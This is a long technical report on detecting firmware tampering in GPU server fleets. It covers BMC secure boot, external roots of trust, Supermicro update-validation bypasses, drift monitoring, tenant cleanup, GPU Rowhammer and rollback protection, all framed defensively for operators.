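Secure boot protects a BMC only up to the last stage it verifies. Supermicro's documentation for its X13SEM-F board describes a root-of-trust feature for BMC firmware. Ivanov's team found that the feature checked only the bootloader, and the BMC started a kernel that the team had modified. A buyer who asks whether a BMC has secure boot should also ask which code it verifies.

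#### The external chip

A separate chip, often called a platform root of trust, can hold the BMC in reset, which stops its processor from running code. The chip reads the BMC's flash, checks the firmware's signature and then releases the BMC. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in this kind of chip, describes OpenPRoT, an open-source version of the chip's software that can also attest through SPDM and accept updates.

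NVIDIA gives its external chips control over updates as well. A reply about the H100 in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* says that the chip "owns the onboard FLASH", and that it therefore made sense for the same chip to read and authenticate the contents. If the chip controls writes to the BMC's flash in the same way, an attacker who has taken over the BMC still can't install altered firmware unless the chip accepts it.

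| Check | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check at update | Altered or damaged update files | Firmware written to flash by another route |
| Check at every start | Altered code in the stages it covers | Altered code in later stages |
| External chip | Altered firmware, even if the BMC's own checks are faulty | Flaws in the chip's own firmware, or tampering with the wiring |

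None of the three would detect an attacker who logs in through a flaw such as CVE-2024-54085 and works only in the BMC's memory, because the firmware in flash stays the same.

### What the external chip reports

The chips in NVIDIA's switch trays return 64 numbered measurements, some of them unused. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, these include a hash of each of the two stored copies of a component's firmware and a hash of the firmware that started.

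Other measurements describe protection against old firmware. They include the security version of each firmware copy and hashes of the fuses that block old versions and cancel old signing keys. Unlike the hashes of the BlueField-3's rollback counters, these fuse hashes have reference values, so a verifier can confirm that a tray has the protection NVIDIA intended.

The chip also counts how many times anyone has installed a debug token. If someone with a technician's credentials unlocks a chip with a debug token and removes the token before the next check, that check will find no token, but the count will have risen by one.

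A healthy tray can fail the comparison just after an update, because the component starts from the new firmware while the second copy is still the old version. The chip then updates that copy in the background, which takes a few minutes. A verifier that checks before this finishes gets two different hashes, so it should wait and check again before raising an alarm.

NVIDIA labels the hashes of the two copies "cached". This suggests the chip reports values it calculated earlier rather than rereading the flash for each request. If so, somebody who rewired the flash to bypass the chip might go unnoticed until the next restart.

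The external chip adds firmware that the operator has to maintain. NVIDIA's *Updating BMC EROT on the Motherboard Tray* shows an example in which new firmware for the BMC's chip in a DGX B200 installs in nine seconds. To activate it, the operator must shut the server down and disconnect every power supply for five or six minutes. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on the BlueField-2 DPU allows 15 to 20 minutes to update the DPU's BMC, and the DPU's external chip needs a separate update.

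### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

A signature check can pass altered firmware if an attacker can influence what it checks. Supermicro's BMC updates had this flaw. The uploaded file contained a table describing which of its parts the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that table to calculate the hash. An attacker who changed the table could make the BMC check genuine content, which matched the manufacturer's real signature, but install something else.

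An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC first, which is one reason the latest flaws in the series have a severity score of 7.2 and not higher.

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly, a company that sells firmware security tools, then found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in the different checking code that other Supermicro boards use. Supermicro fixed both, and the two companies disclosed them in September.

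Those fixes were also incomplete. They added restrictions on the table but still allowed an attacker to alter it. On one board, the new version dropped restrictions that the previous fix had introduced. Binarly reported a further bypass on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026).

Supermicro published its next fixes in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) explains that they tie the table to the signed content, so any change to the table that would help an attacker also changes the hash, and the signature no longer matches. Ivanov reviewed the new code on two boards and concluded that it blocks the known attacks and others of the same kind. This conclusion is more convincing because Binarly had already defeated two sets of fixes and had a strong commercial reason to announce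 a third success.

The fixes also stopped administrators from reinstalling older firmware. Before the fixes, the X13SEM-F accepted older, vulnerable versions, although Supermicro describes rollback protection as part of its update process.

Ivanov remained concerned that Supermicro still signs firmware with the same private keys, so the vulnerable old versions have valid signatures. Other checks now reject those versions, but if someone found a way around them, the signature check would offer no second defence unless Supermicro changed its keys.

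Ivanov is also concerned about where the X13SEM-F runs its checks. The original code ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's ordinary operating system. Supermicro put the new checks in the ordinary system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could bypass them. Ivanov could not find out why Supermicro did this. The concern has some practical relevance because Thomas-Krenn-Wiki's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) describes a later flaw that let an attacker with a valid login run code on Supermicro BMCs, though it doesn't specify whether that code would have full control.

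Supermicro lists more than 100 affected products and says it knows of no malicious use of the latest flaws. Some boards need an interim firmware version before they can accept the fix. An operator has to approve that version for the upgrade and remove it from the approved list afterwards.

An external check with its own reference values could have exposed altered firmware throughout the year. If a separate chip had hashed all the code in flash, and a verifier had compared the result with Supermicro's published value, the altered part would have produced a mismatch. This works only if the chip gets its list of what to hash from somewhere other than the image it is checking.

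### OpenBMC and proprietary firmware

A verifier checks OpenBMC and proprietary firmware in the same way, by looking for the hash it receives among the reference values. The two differ in how much anyone can find out about the hashed firmware.

With OpenBMC, a reviewer can read the code that checks updates, see where it runs, and examine any fix line by line. For Supermicro's firmware, Ivanov had to reverse engineer each new version to learn whether the fix worked.

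However, server makers adapt OpenBMC to their own boards, so a review of the public code may not cover everything they ship. Moore's conference talk *Lights Out* (2026), which presents the research behind runZero's disclosure, lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies among OpenBMC's users. The advantage of open code is greatest for an operator that builds OpenBMC itself, or whose supplier publishes the exact source of each release.

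Outsiders can often inspect proprietary firmware. Moore's team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. For 33 of the manufacturers, they unpacked at least one complete file system with ordinary tools and no secret keys. An operator, or a company it hires, can use the unpacked files to list the software libraries inside and compare one release with the next. HPE's iLO took more work because its image lacks the usual kind of file system.

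OpenBMC has had serious flaws even though its code is public. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists it as affected, alongside AMI's MegaRAC, Dell's iDRAC, HPE's iLO and Supermicro's software. A flaw in OpenBMC's code can affect every manufacturer that uses it, as can a flaw in AMI's. But OpenBMC users can read the fix before their supplier ships it and later check whether the supplier included it.

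### Reading the flash chip directly

An operator that doesn't trust anything a BMC reports can read the BMC's flash chip directly. A technician takes the server out of service, disconnects the power, attaches a reader to the chip and copies its contents. The BMC's software isn't running, so it can't substitute a clean copy or a false version number. This would have exposed iLOBleed even if the login page hadn't looked outdated.

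The copy also includes material that signed measurements often leave out, such as accounts, settings and apparently unused space.

A hash of the whole chip would never match the manufacturer's file, because settings, logs and keys differ from one board to the next. The operator has to separate the fixed code from the parts that change before comparing the copy with the file. It should take the map of these parts from the manufacturer's original file, since relying on a map inside the suspect copy would repeat Supermicro's mistake. The operator must also protect the copy, because it may contain passwords, which BMCs that support the older IPMI protocol have to store in a recoverable form.

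The method cannot detect anything that exists only in memory, and disconnecting the power erases it. The check also takes an expensive machine out of service, and a careless technician can damage the board. Few operators could check every server this way, but they can check a random sample.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 servers arrive with the same implant, and the operator reads the flash of 100 chosen at random. Each altered server has about a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is:

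*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

If only one server has been altered, the chance that the sample includes it falls to 10%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable test for a problem that affected a whole delivery, but a poor one for an attack on a single machine. If the operator already suspects a particular server, it should read that server's firmware.

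## How are unauthorised changes detected after deployment?

Operators detect unauthorised changes by repeating the checks they made when a server arrived and comparing the results with its approved state. Most differences have a harmless cause, such as a repair or an update that failed on a few machines. Operators therefore need accurate maintenance records to distinguish these differences from unauthorised changes.

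### The monitoring loop

The work repeats in seven steps:

1. Record the approved state of each server, including its parts, firmware hashes and security settings.
2. Collect new evidence, signed over a new nonce wherever the device supports it.
3. Compare the evidence with the approved state.
4. Match each difference to an authorised change.
5. Investigate any difference that has no match.
6. Isolate the server if nobody can quickly explain the difference.
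7. Restore known-good firmware and settings, check the server again, and update the record.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how the company handles the first step. Google's management software creates a signed file, called a policy, for each machine. The policy lists every root of trust in the machine, with its identity, its location, the firmware it should run and the measurements it should report. The software issues a new policy whenever Google changes the machine's intended hardware or software, for example when a technician swaps a part.

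Google stores the policy on the machine it describes, so the verifier doesn't depend on a central database that might be unavailable. The policy's signature prevents an attacker from editing it, but the attacker could still present an old policy that matches vulnerable firmware. To prevent this, each policy has a serial number that Google revokes when it issues a replacement. Every verifier keeps its own copy of the revocation list.

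A server's firmware can also stop matching the approved version without anyone changing the server. NICo, NVIDIA's server-management software, updates host and management controller (BMC) firmware only on servers that have no customer. If one customer keeps a server for a year, the approved version changes but the server keeps running the old one.

### Firmware drift and configuration drift

A changed firmware hash means the device has different code, but a change in settings can weaken a server just as much without changing any firmware hash. For example, an administrator might turn off Secure Boot to test a driver and forget to turn it back on, or an intruder might turn it off deliberately.

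The table lists five settings to monitor. Its TPM registers come from NVIDIA's example from a Dell server, and NVIDIA warns that other platforms may fill them differently.

| Setting | Where the operator can read it | Signed? | What an unauthorised change could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | TPM register 7 | Yes | Unapproved start-up code |
| Boot order | TPM register 1 | Yes | Starting from a disk or network image the attacker chose |
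| Debug access | SPDM measurements or the GPU's report | Yes | Reading keys or changing firmware |
| BMC accounts | Redfish | No | A lasting login to the server's management controls |
| Confidential-computing mode | NVIDIA's command-line tool on the host | No | Access by the host to a customer's data on the GPU |

Confirming that Secure Boot is on isn't enough, because it would still accept an attacker's code if the attacker had added a key to its list of trusted signers. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, Azure checks the lists of trusted and blocked software on each host, who may change those lists, and that debugging was off when the host started.

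Accounts on the baseboard management controller (BMC) are harder to monitor because the BMC itself supplies the list of accounts, which compromised firmware could falsify. The operator should verify the BMC's firmware first, then compare the accounts and their privileges with the approved ones.

Someone also has to decide whether a changed setting was intentional. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the parts of a configuration, including BIOS settings, BMC firmware and confidential-computing mode, with a column for the evidence behind each part and the team responsible for it. Whoever receives an alert can use such a record to find out which team to ask about the change.

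### When to check

The first check comes at delivery. NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* says that NICo compares a new server's parts with the expected model, updates firmware that doesn't meet the site's baseline, and quarantines any server it can't bring up to that baseline. An operator that suspects tampering in transit should measure the delivered firmware before updating it, because the update may erase the evidence.

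A check at every start is especially useful for firmware, because many devices measure their firmware only at startup and altered firmware in storage usually doesn't run until then.

Maintenance needs a separate check because technicians handle the hardware, swap parts and sometimes unlock debug functions. The operator should confirm that the intended change happened and that nothing else changed.

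Periodic checks cover servers that run for months without a restart, but NICo doesn't repeat its measured-boot check during a rental. A server on a six-month rental may therefore go six months without one. NICo monitors hardware health during the rental, using Redfish and a program on the DPU, but health readings don't prove which firmware a device is running.

#### Between customers

Cloudborne, the firmware change that survived IBM's cleaning process, is the classic case for checking a server between customers. Eclypsium chose a data centre with few servers of one type to have a good chance of renting the same one again, which it recognised by its serial number. It had changed one bit of a comment in a text file. The BMC would presumably have reported the same version number afterwards, so a version check would have missed the change, but a hash of the firmware would have detected it.

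The BMC's logs and root password also carried over between rentals. A new customer could see from the logs what the previous one had done, and a former customer who knew the password could use it against the next customer.

Eclypsium first reported the problem to IBM in September 2018. IBM responded publicly on 25 February 2019 and rated it low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to IBM's machines the next morning, despite the new policy of reinstalling firmware.

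Current software cleans more thoroughly, but it may still leave firmware in place. According to NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, NICo restarts a returned server from its own image, moves it off the customer's network, erases its drives, resets its InfiniBand connections and takes a new inventory. Reinstalling firmware is a manual step for sites whose policy requires it. NVIDIA's lifecycle overview lists "firmware integrity revalidation" as part of the cleanup, but the instructions for operators describe a check that the firmware matches the site's default version.

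A one-bit change to the BMC could therefore pass this cleanup. Measured boot wouldn't detect the change, because it doesn't cover the BMC, and NVIDIA leaves measured boot off by default. NICo does make such a change harder to install by blocking the internal channel between the host and the BMC while a customer has the server. Eclypsium had identified that channel as a route for sending commands without a login.

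*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports similar problems at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The team tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At one provider, machines were "clearly being shared between tenants without fresh provisioning". The team also found at least one server that gave its customer a direct link to the BlueField DPU.

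NVIDIA's default setting for these DPUs trusts the host's administrator, who in a GPU cloud is often the customer. That customer can use the link to install a new operating system on the DPU. Reinstalling the host doesn't change the DPU, so Nanos and colleagues advise providers to reinstall the DPU's firmware and operating system between customers as well. They checked only a handful of providers for the link, so their finding doesn't show how common the problem is.

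### How long a change can go unnoticed

#### Illustrative calculation: detection delay

Suppose an operator checks every server's BMC accounts at noon each day, and an attacker adds an account at a random time and leaves it there. The wait until the next check is anything from zero to 24 hours, so on average:

*delay = ½ × 24 hours = 12 hours*

With hourly checks, the average falls to 30 minutes.

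An attacker who removes the account before the next check may escape entirely:

| Time | Event | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Scheduled check | 3 | Pass |
| Monday 14:00 | Attacker adds an account | 4 | No check |
| Monday 17:00 | Attacker deletes the account | 3 | No check |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Scheduled check | 3 | Pass |

The account existed for three hours. If the attacker chose the time at random, the chance that a daily check fell within those hours is:

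*3 ÷ 24 = 12.5%*

An attacker who knows about the noon check can reduce that chance to zero. The operator can prevent this by picking a new random time each day. The average delay for a lasting change then rises from 12 hours to 14, because two checks can be almost 48 hours apart, but the attacker can no longer plan around them. Someone who repeats the three-hour intrusion at the same time on ten different days has a good chance of meeting a check:

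*1 − 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 74%*

Cumulative records are a better defence against brief changes. If the BMC immediately sends each log entry to another server, an intruder who later takes over the BMC can't delete the entries already sent. Counters, such as the debug-token count in NVIDIA's switch trays, work similarly.

More frequent checks don't shorten the delay for devices that measure their firmware only at start-up.

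### Sorting harmless alerts from serious ones

#### Illustrative calculation: daily alerts

Suppose an operator checks 5,000 servers once a day, and 0.4% of the checks find a harmless mismatch:

*5,000 × 0.004 = 20 alerts a day*

Suppose also that staff need half an hour to investigate each one, and that the operator's change records explain 17 of the 20.

| | Without change records | With change records |
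|---|---|---|
| Alerts to investigate each day | 20 | 3 |
| Staff time each day | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Harmless alerts to investigate each year | 7,300 | 1,095 |

If one real attack also causes an alert that year, it will be one of about 7,300 alerts without the records, or one of about 1,100 with them. Even with the records, staff will investigate only harmless alerts for months at a time, and they may start closing alerts without looking at them.

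Hourly checks at the same error rate would produce 480 alerts a day before matching. An operator that wants to detect changes sooner therefore has to reduce false mismatches first, or group repeated alerts about the same fault.

#### What a change record needs

A useful change record lists the servers and component affected, the period of the planned work, and the hash or setting that should result. The software should close an alert only if the detected change matches all of these. If it checked only the time, an attacker could install altered firmware during a planned update and the software would dismiss the alert. The account that installs updates shouldn't be able to create or approve change records, because otherwise an attacker who stole it could authorise their own change.

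The comparison also detects failed updates. If the records list an update but the server still reports the old hash, the server may still have the flaw the update was meant to fix.

In practice, many mismatches occur together, although the calculation treats them as independent. Google says that most of its attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts. Its systems automatically stop a rollout when failures rise, and alert the engineers responsible. NVIDIA says that NICo can release firmware in phases, each limited to a share of the eligible racks. If the first phase covers 1% of 5,000 servers, a faulty release causes 50 alerts instead of 5,000.

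### What large operators publish

Google checks a machine just before giving it work. The job scheduler requests signed measurements and compares them with the machine's policy. A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials for the job. One that fails gets no customer jobs, and the repair system tries to reinstall its software automatically.

Microsoft says Azure has millions of servers, with thousands more joining each day and thousands undergoing maintenance. Each server must prove its start-up state before it can handle customer data. It then receives credentials that it can unlock only if its TPM registers hold particular values, which they won't if the server started differently. A failed check blocks all communication with the server, and Microsoft says its staff investigate the cause before anyone repairs the machine.

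Google and Microsoft respond to a failed check in different orders. Google's automatic repair suits a fleet in which most failures are bugs, and firmware that still doesn't match after the repair will fail the next check. But reinstalling software first can destroy evidence of an attack. Microsoft's approach preserves more evidence but keeps servers out of use for longer. Neither company's description includes a failure rate, a false-alarm rate or a typical detection time, so outsiders can't judge how well either system works.

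Cloudflare, which runs a global network of servers, has focused on repair. In *Automated Bare-Metal Remediation*, Ajah and Zantedeschi call detecting a firmware compromise "a solved problem" for the largest operators, and say that a server that fails its Secure Boot check typically sits unused until somebody repairs it by hand. "Solved" is too strong for a whole AI server, since measured boot doesn't cover DPUs or optical modules, but it is fairer for the host's own start-up process, which is the subject of their work.

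Their proposed fix sends a small program over the network to the server during startup. If the program finds an unauthorised change, it leaves an instruction for the host firmware, apparently to restore default settings. This lets Cloudflare avoid distributing a signed tool that can erase Secure Boot keys, which would be dangerous if an attacker obtained it. Because the host firmware has to carry out the instruction, the method works better against changed settings than against malicious firmware. Ajah and Zantedeschi were still adapting the design with server makers when they presented it for feedback, so there are no results yet.

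### NVIDIA's fleet monitoring software

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service, combines its signed GPU check with health monitoring. According to NVIDIA, it tracks temperature, power use, errors and performance, and helps operators check that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent across the fleet. The program on each server only reads data and can't change the host's configuration. NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so customers can see what it collects.

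NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a service that shows the GPU integrity result on each machine's status page and can send alerts by email, Slack or an automated web message. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, which helps an operator who discovers an intrusion months later find out when it began.

Muting an alert silences it across the whole fleet, so an administrator who mutes an alert because of one faulty server could miss the same alert on all the others.

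Apart from the GPU's signed evidence, the service relies on what the host reports, so it has the same weakness as other in-band tools. If a server stops reporting, the operator should count that as a failed check.

#### When the monitoring tool is the target

Monitoring software can have flaws of its own. DCGM Exporter is a separate NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU readings over the network for other monitoring systems to collect. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reported in October that the security company Lava had found a flaw in the tool. An attacker could crash it without logging in by sending its debugging functions so many simultaneous requests that it ran out of memory. NVIDIA had published a security bulletin on 28 July and rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10.

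In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, that exposed the exporter to the internet. None required a login to read the data, which covered over 12,000 GPUs and included their models, identifiers and how heavily each was in use. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging functions. The team reproduced the problem with an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official version of the tool, having first blamed the operators' settings.

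INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists loss of service and disclosure of information as the possible effects. The flaw therefore doesn't let an attacker change firmware, but it could help an attacker hide an intrusion by crashing the exporter before tampering with a server. Staff might mistake the missing data for an ordinary software fault.

In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its equivalent tool that could cause drift by letting a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without logging in. AMD rated the flaw's severity 9.2, but it affected only installations from one type of software package. AMD also says the network restrictions in most data centres reduce the risk considerably. Operators can limit both problems by updating the tools and allowing only their own monitoring servers to connect to them.

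### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, SP 800-193, sets out how a device should withstand tampering. Regenscheid based the 2017 draft on three principles. Protection keeps firmware and critical data intact, for example by accepting only authentic updates. Detection finds corruption that gets past protection. Recovery restores the firmware and data to a good state. Critical data includes the settings a device needs to start and stay secure, so the guidelines cover configuration drift as well as altered code.

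In AMI's summary of the final 2018 version, a device should detect an unauthorised change before running the altered code. AMI also describes three levels for a whole platform:

| Level | What every critical device must do |
|---|---|
| Protected | Prevent unauthorised changes, though it may be unable to recover fully from one |
| Recoverable | Detect corruption and repair it |
| Resilient | Meet all the guidelines for protection, detection and recovery |

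AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* points out that the guidelines apply to management controllers, drives, network controllers and GPUs as well as the BIOS. A server may have a BIOS that repairs itself but a network card that can't, so a buyer should ask the supplier which level each device meets.

The recovery requirements cover only firmware and critical data. After an attack, the operator still has to rebuild the operating system and restore its files.

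#### Why the BMC can't be trusted to repair itself

Operators usually reinstall firmware by uploading it to the BMC, but a compromised BMC can fake a successful update, as iLOBleed did. It could also install a clean BIOS to pass the next check, then alter the BIOS again later.

The operator needs to be able to write firmware without interference from the BMC. An external root of trust can make this possible if it controls the flash memory. Google places its Titan security chip between the boot flash and the devices that boot from it, including the BMC and the main processor. On a server without such a chip, a technician can write directly to the flash with the power off, or replace the board.

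#### From isolation to return

To isolate a server, the operator should remove it from the job scheduler and cancel its credentials. The operator should also disconnect it from the management network, because a compromised BMC could use that network to attack other servers. If the DPU is suspect, the operator has to block traffic at the switch, since the DPU would otherwise be enforcing its own isolation.

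Before repairing anything, investigators should save the signed reports, the logs and a copy of the flash memory. They should also decide whether to copy the server's working memory before they cut the power.

The operator should reinstall the BMC's firmware first, because a malicious BMC could undo a repair to the BIOS. The firmware should come from a trusted source and be installed by a route the BMC doesn't control. The operator can then reinstall the other firmware the BMC was able to change, including that of the BIOS and any second controller on the GPU board, and reinstall the DPU's firmware separately.

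A stolen password can still work after clean firmware is installed. Cloudborne's unchanged root password is one reason to replace every login and key the attacker could have read. NVIDIA says NICo can change BMC and UEFI passwords while a server has no customer. The operator also has to fix the flaw or setting that let the attacker in, because reinstalling the same vulnerable version would allow the same attack. The server can return to service once new signed evidence matches its approved state and a technician has directly checked any part that can't produce signed evidence.

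## What can a passing check miss?

A passing check shows that a report contains the right hashes and was signed with the right key. It can miss a flaw in the approved firmware, a change made after the measurement, or a report that an attacker signed with a stolen key. It also relies on the manufacturer's honesty and on circuits that no firmware hash describes. Better checks reduce some of these risks, but others require locked doors, restricted networks or an examination of the chip.

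### Genuine firmware with an old flaw

On 22 October 2026 the open-source project TianoCore disclosed a flaw in EDK II, the code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) names AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the suppliers that use EDK II. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the driver that lets a server load its operating system over the network. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

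An attacker needs no password, but has to reach the server over the network during a network start-up. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that the attacker can always crash the server, but must know its firmware build to run code on it. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, plays down the danger to ordinary users, since the attack is possible only for moments and home computers rarely start over a network. Data centres are more exposed because operators use network start-up to install many servers at once. A GPU cloud that reinstalls servers this way between customers gives attackers an opportunity at every handover.

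To test how far an attacker could get, Google's researchers ran code that kept the machine from crashing and disabled the signature checks in the running firmware. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on.

Like AMI's flawed BMC software, the vulnerable firmware passes every check because its hash is approved. An attack can leave that hash unchanged because the malicious code runs in memory after the measurement. The firmware also sends the TPM the hashes of whatever it starts next, so an attacker who can disable its signature checks could probably make it send approved hashes for an unapproved operating system. According to Slashdot, the attack code runs only once, but it can install other malware that runs every time the machine starts.

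The flaw went unnoticed for 18 years, even though other researchers had examined the same package. In *PixieFail*, the French security company Quarkslab describes nine vulnerabilities it found in the package during what it called a cursory inspection. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The faulty calculation enters the code |
| November 2010 | New code carries the fault into the IPv6 part of the driver |
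| January 2024 | Quarkslab's nine flaws become public |
| May 2026 | Google finds the 2008 flaw with its Gemini models |
| Early September 2026 | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently, from the source code alone |
| September 2026 | AMI posts a fix in public, which reveals the flaw |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
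| January 2027 | The date on which Google and Anthropic had planned to disclose the flaw |

ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that the project's maintainers now see little benefit in keeping such discoveries secret, because others can cheaply repeat them with AI. The two discoveries came four months apart, which supports that view. Operators should therefore expect attackers to exploit firmware flaws sooner after discovery.

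Patches will take much longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach working machines, and ThreatRoundup reports that Anthropic estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes. Counting from mid-October, many servers would remain vulnerable until between April and October 2027. HPE had fixed firmware for several server families by mid-November. Supermicro offers fixed firmware for many older boards only on request.

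ThreatRoundup found no reports of real attacks by 2 December, but exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories. If an operator's supplier has no fix yet, removing the flawed version from the approved list would make its whole fleet fail the check. In the meantime, the operator can turn off network boot on servers that don't need it, isolate the network it uses to install the others, and filter out the oversized error messages that trigger the flaw. It should also check which fix it has installed, because an update to OVMF, the UEFI firmware for virtual machines, protects those virtual machines but doesn't change the physical server's BIOS.

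Another flaw of this kind that year was a Secure Boot bypass involving the UEFI Shell, a command-line tool found in some firmware. CERT/CC (2026), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosures, published manufacturers' statements about it. GIGABYTE confirmed a logic error in AMI's firmware, and Cisco said its UCS servers had a variation of the problem. Somebody has to read the code to find such errors, whether in an independent review or with an AI model.

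### Old versions with valid signatures

After an operator installs a fix, the flawed version still has a valid signature. An attacker who can start an update might reinstall it, as BlackTech did with Cisco's older software. Devices can prevent this with a counter that only goes up.

Many chips build the counter from fuses. The manufacturer's signature covers the firmware's security version number, and the chip applies this rule at start-up:

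*start only if security version ≥ number of blown fuses*

Suppose a chip has 16 fuses for this purpose and five are blown. It starts firmware with security version 5 but won't start version 4. The manufacturer then fixes a serious flaw and releases version 6. Once the new firmware has started successfully, the chip blows a sixth fuse, and version 5 can never run on it again.

Counting blown fuses uses them up quickly, but the chip can't store the count as an ordinary binary number because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means changing two ones back to zeros, and a blown fuse can't be repaired. Once all sixteen fuses were blown, this chip couldn't block any more old versions, so manufacturers tend to raise the count only for serious flaws. An operator therefore can't assume that every update blocks the version before it.

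Rollback protection causes other problems. If the new firmware slows training or doesn't work with a driver, the operator can't return to the old version and has to wait for another release. A backup copy with a security version below the counter won't start either, so a device that raises its counter before updating its backup may have no usable backup. Technicians also have to update spare parts, because a network card that has been on a shelf for a year still has its old counter and will run old firmware until it is updated.

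A minimum version set in the verifier is easier to reverse, because the operator can lower it. But it only detects old firmware and doesn't stop the device from running it.

UEFI Secure Boot relies mainly on a deny list, which works only if somebody keeps it up to date. CERT/CC describes a recent failure involving shim, a small boot loader that lets Linux start under Secure Boot. The security company ESET found several flawed versions that Microsoft's deny list didn't include. Even fully patched machines would run them because the old signatures were still valid.

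Deny lists can also run out of space. In 2020 the response to a flaw called BootHole added about 150 hashes and three certificates, which filled roughly a third of the space a typical machine has for the list. Shim's developers then gave each component a generation number, so one entry can set a minimum and block every version below it. This works like a security version, but the minimum is in rewritable storage instead of fuses.

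### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes code at one moment, normally when the device starts. An attacker can avoid detection by changing something after the measurement, or something that nobody measured, such as the host's GPU driver.

#### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip. The program never writes to those rows, so ordinary access rules don't stop it.

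One flipped bit can ruin a model. University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% in this way, as Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, reports. The reason is the format in which many models store their weights. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent *E*, and the size of the number depends on:

*2^(E − 15)*

A weight of 0.5 has the exponent 01110 (14). If the first bit of the exponent flips, it becomes 11110 (30), and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. That is 65,536 times too large, and it can outweigh everything else the layer computes.

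In April 2026, two teams showed that attackers could use bit flips to take over the host machine as well as the GPU (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). Their attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, corrupt the tables that determine which memory a GPU program may use. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier says is the default BIOS setting. A third team then took control of a machine with an RTX A6000 while the IOMMU was on.

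These cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100, B200 and similar data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Toronto team's attack caused no flips on an A100, an older GPU with HBM. The published attacks therefore demonstrate a danger to workstations and to clouds that rent out GDDR6 cards, but they are weaker evidence of a danger to large training clusters. The failed A100 test doesn't show that HBM is immune, since a different pattern of reads might succeed.

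A flipped bit in a model's weights doesn't change the GPU's signed report.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is the usual defence. It stores extra bits so that it can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two. On the RTX A6000, the Toronto team found that turning ECC on could slow AI models by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. However, the GPUThor attack defeats ECC on that card. An operator can also turn on the IOMMU and avoid running different customers' programs on the same GPU, since the attacker has to run code on the GPU they are attacking.

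A company serving a finished model could check its weights again while they are in memory. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and can read 4.8 TB per second, so reading all of it takes at least:

*141 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.03 seconds*

Even if the calculation took many times longer, a check every few minutes would add little overhead. The check wouldn't work during training, when the weights are supposed to change, and an attacker who controlled the host could falsify the result.

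#### Firmware swapped between the check and the start

If a device runs firmware from the same place where it checked it, an attacker may be able to replace the firmware after the check and before it runs. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a defence against this for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are mainly used in phones and other mobile devices. The problem can arise wherever a host loads firmware onto another chip, though the paper doesn't show a weakness in data-centre GPUs.

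Hasan starts from MOLE, an attack by another research team. A small controller inside the Mali GPU schedules the GPU's work and can access protected memory, and the host's driver loads the controller's firmware without any signature check. An attacker who controlled the operating system could load malicious firmware, then copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second or alter an AI model's results.

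FAARM moves the loading into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. The monitor works through five steps:

1. It computes the hash of the firmware.
2. It checks the manufacturer's signature, which covers the hash and a manifest.
3. It compares the version in the manifest with a stored counter.
4. It writes the firmware into the controller's memory and locks that memory.
5. It updates the counter.

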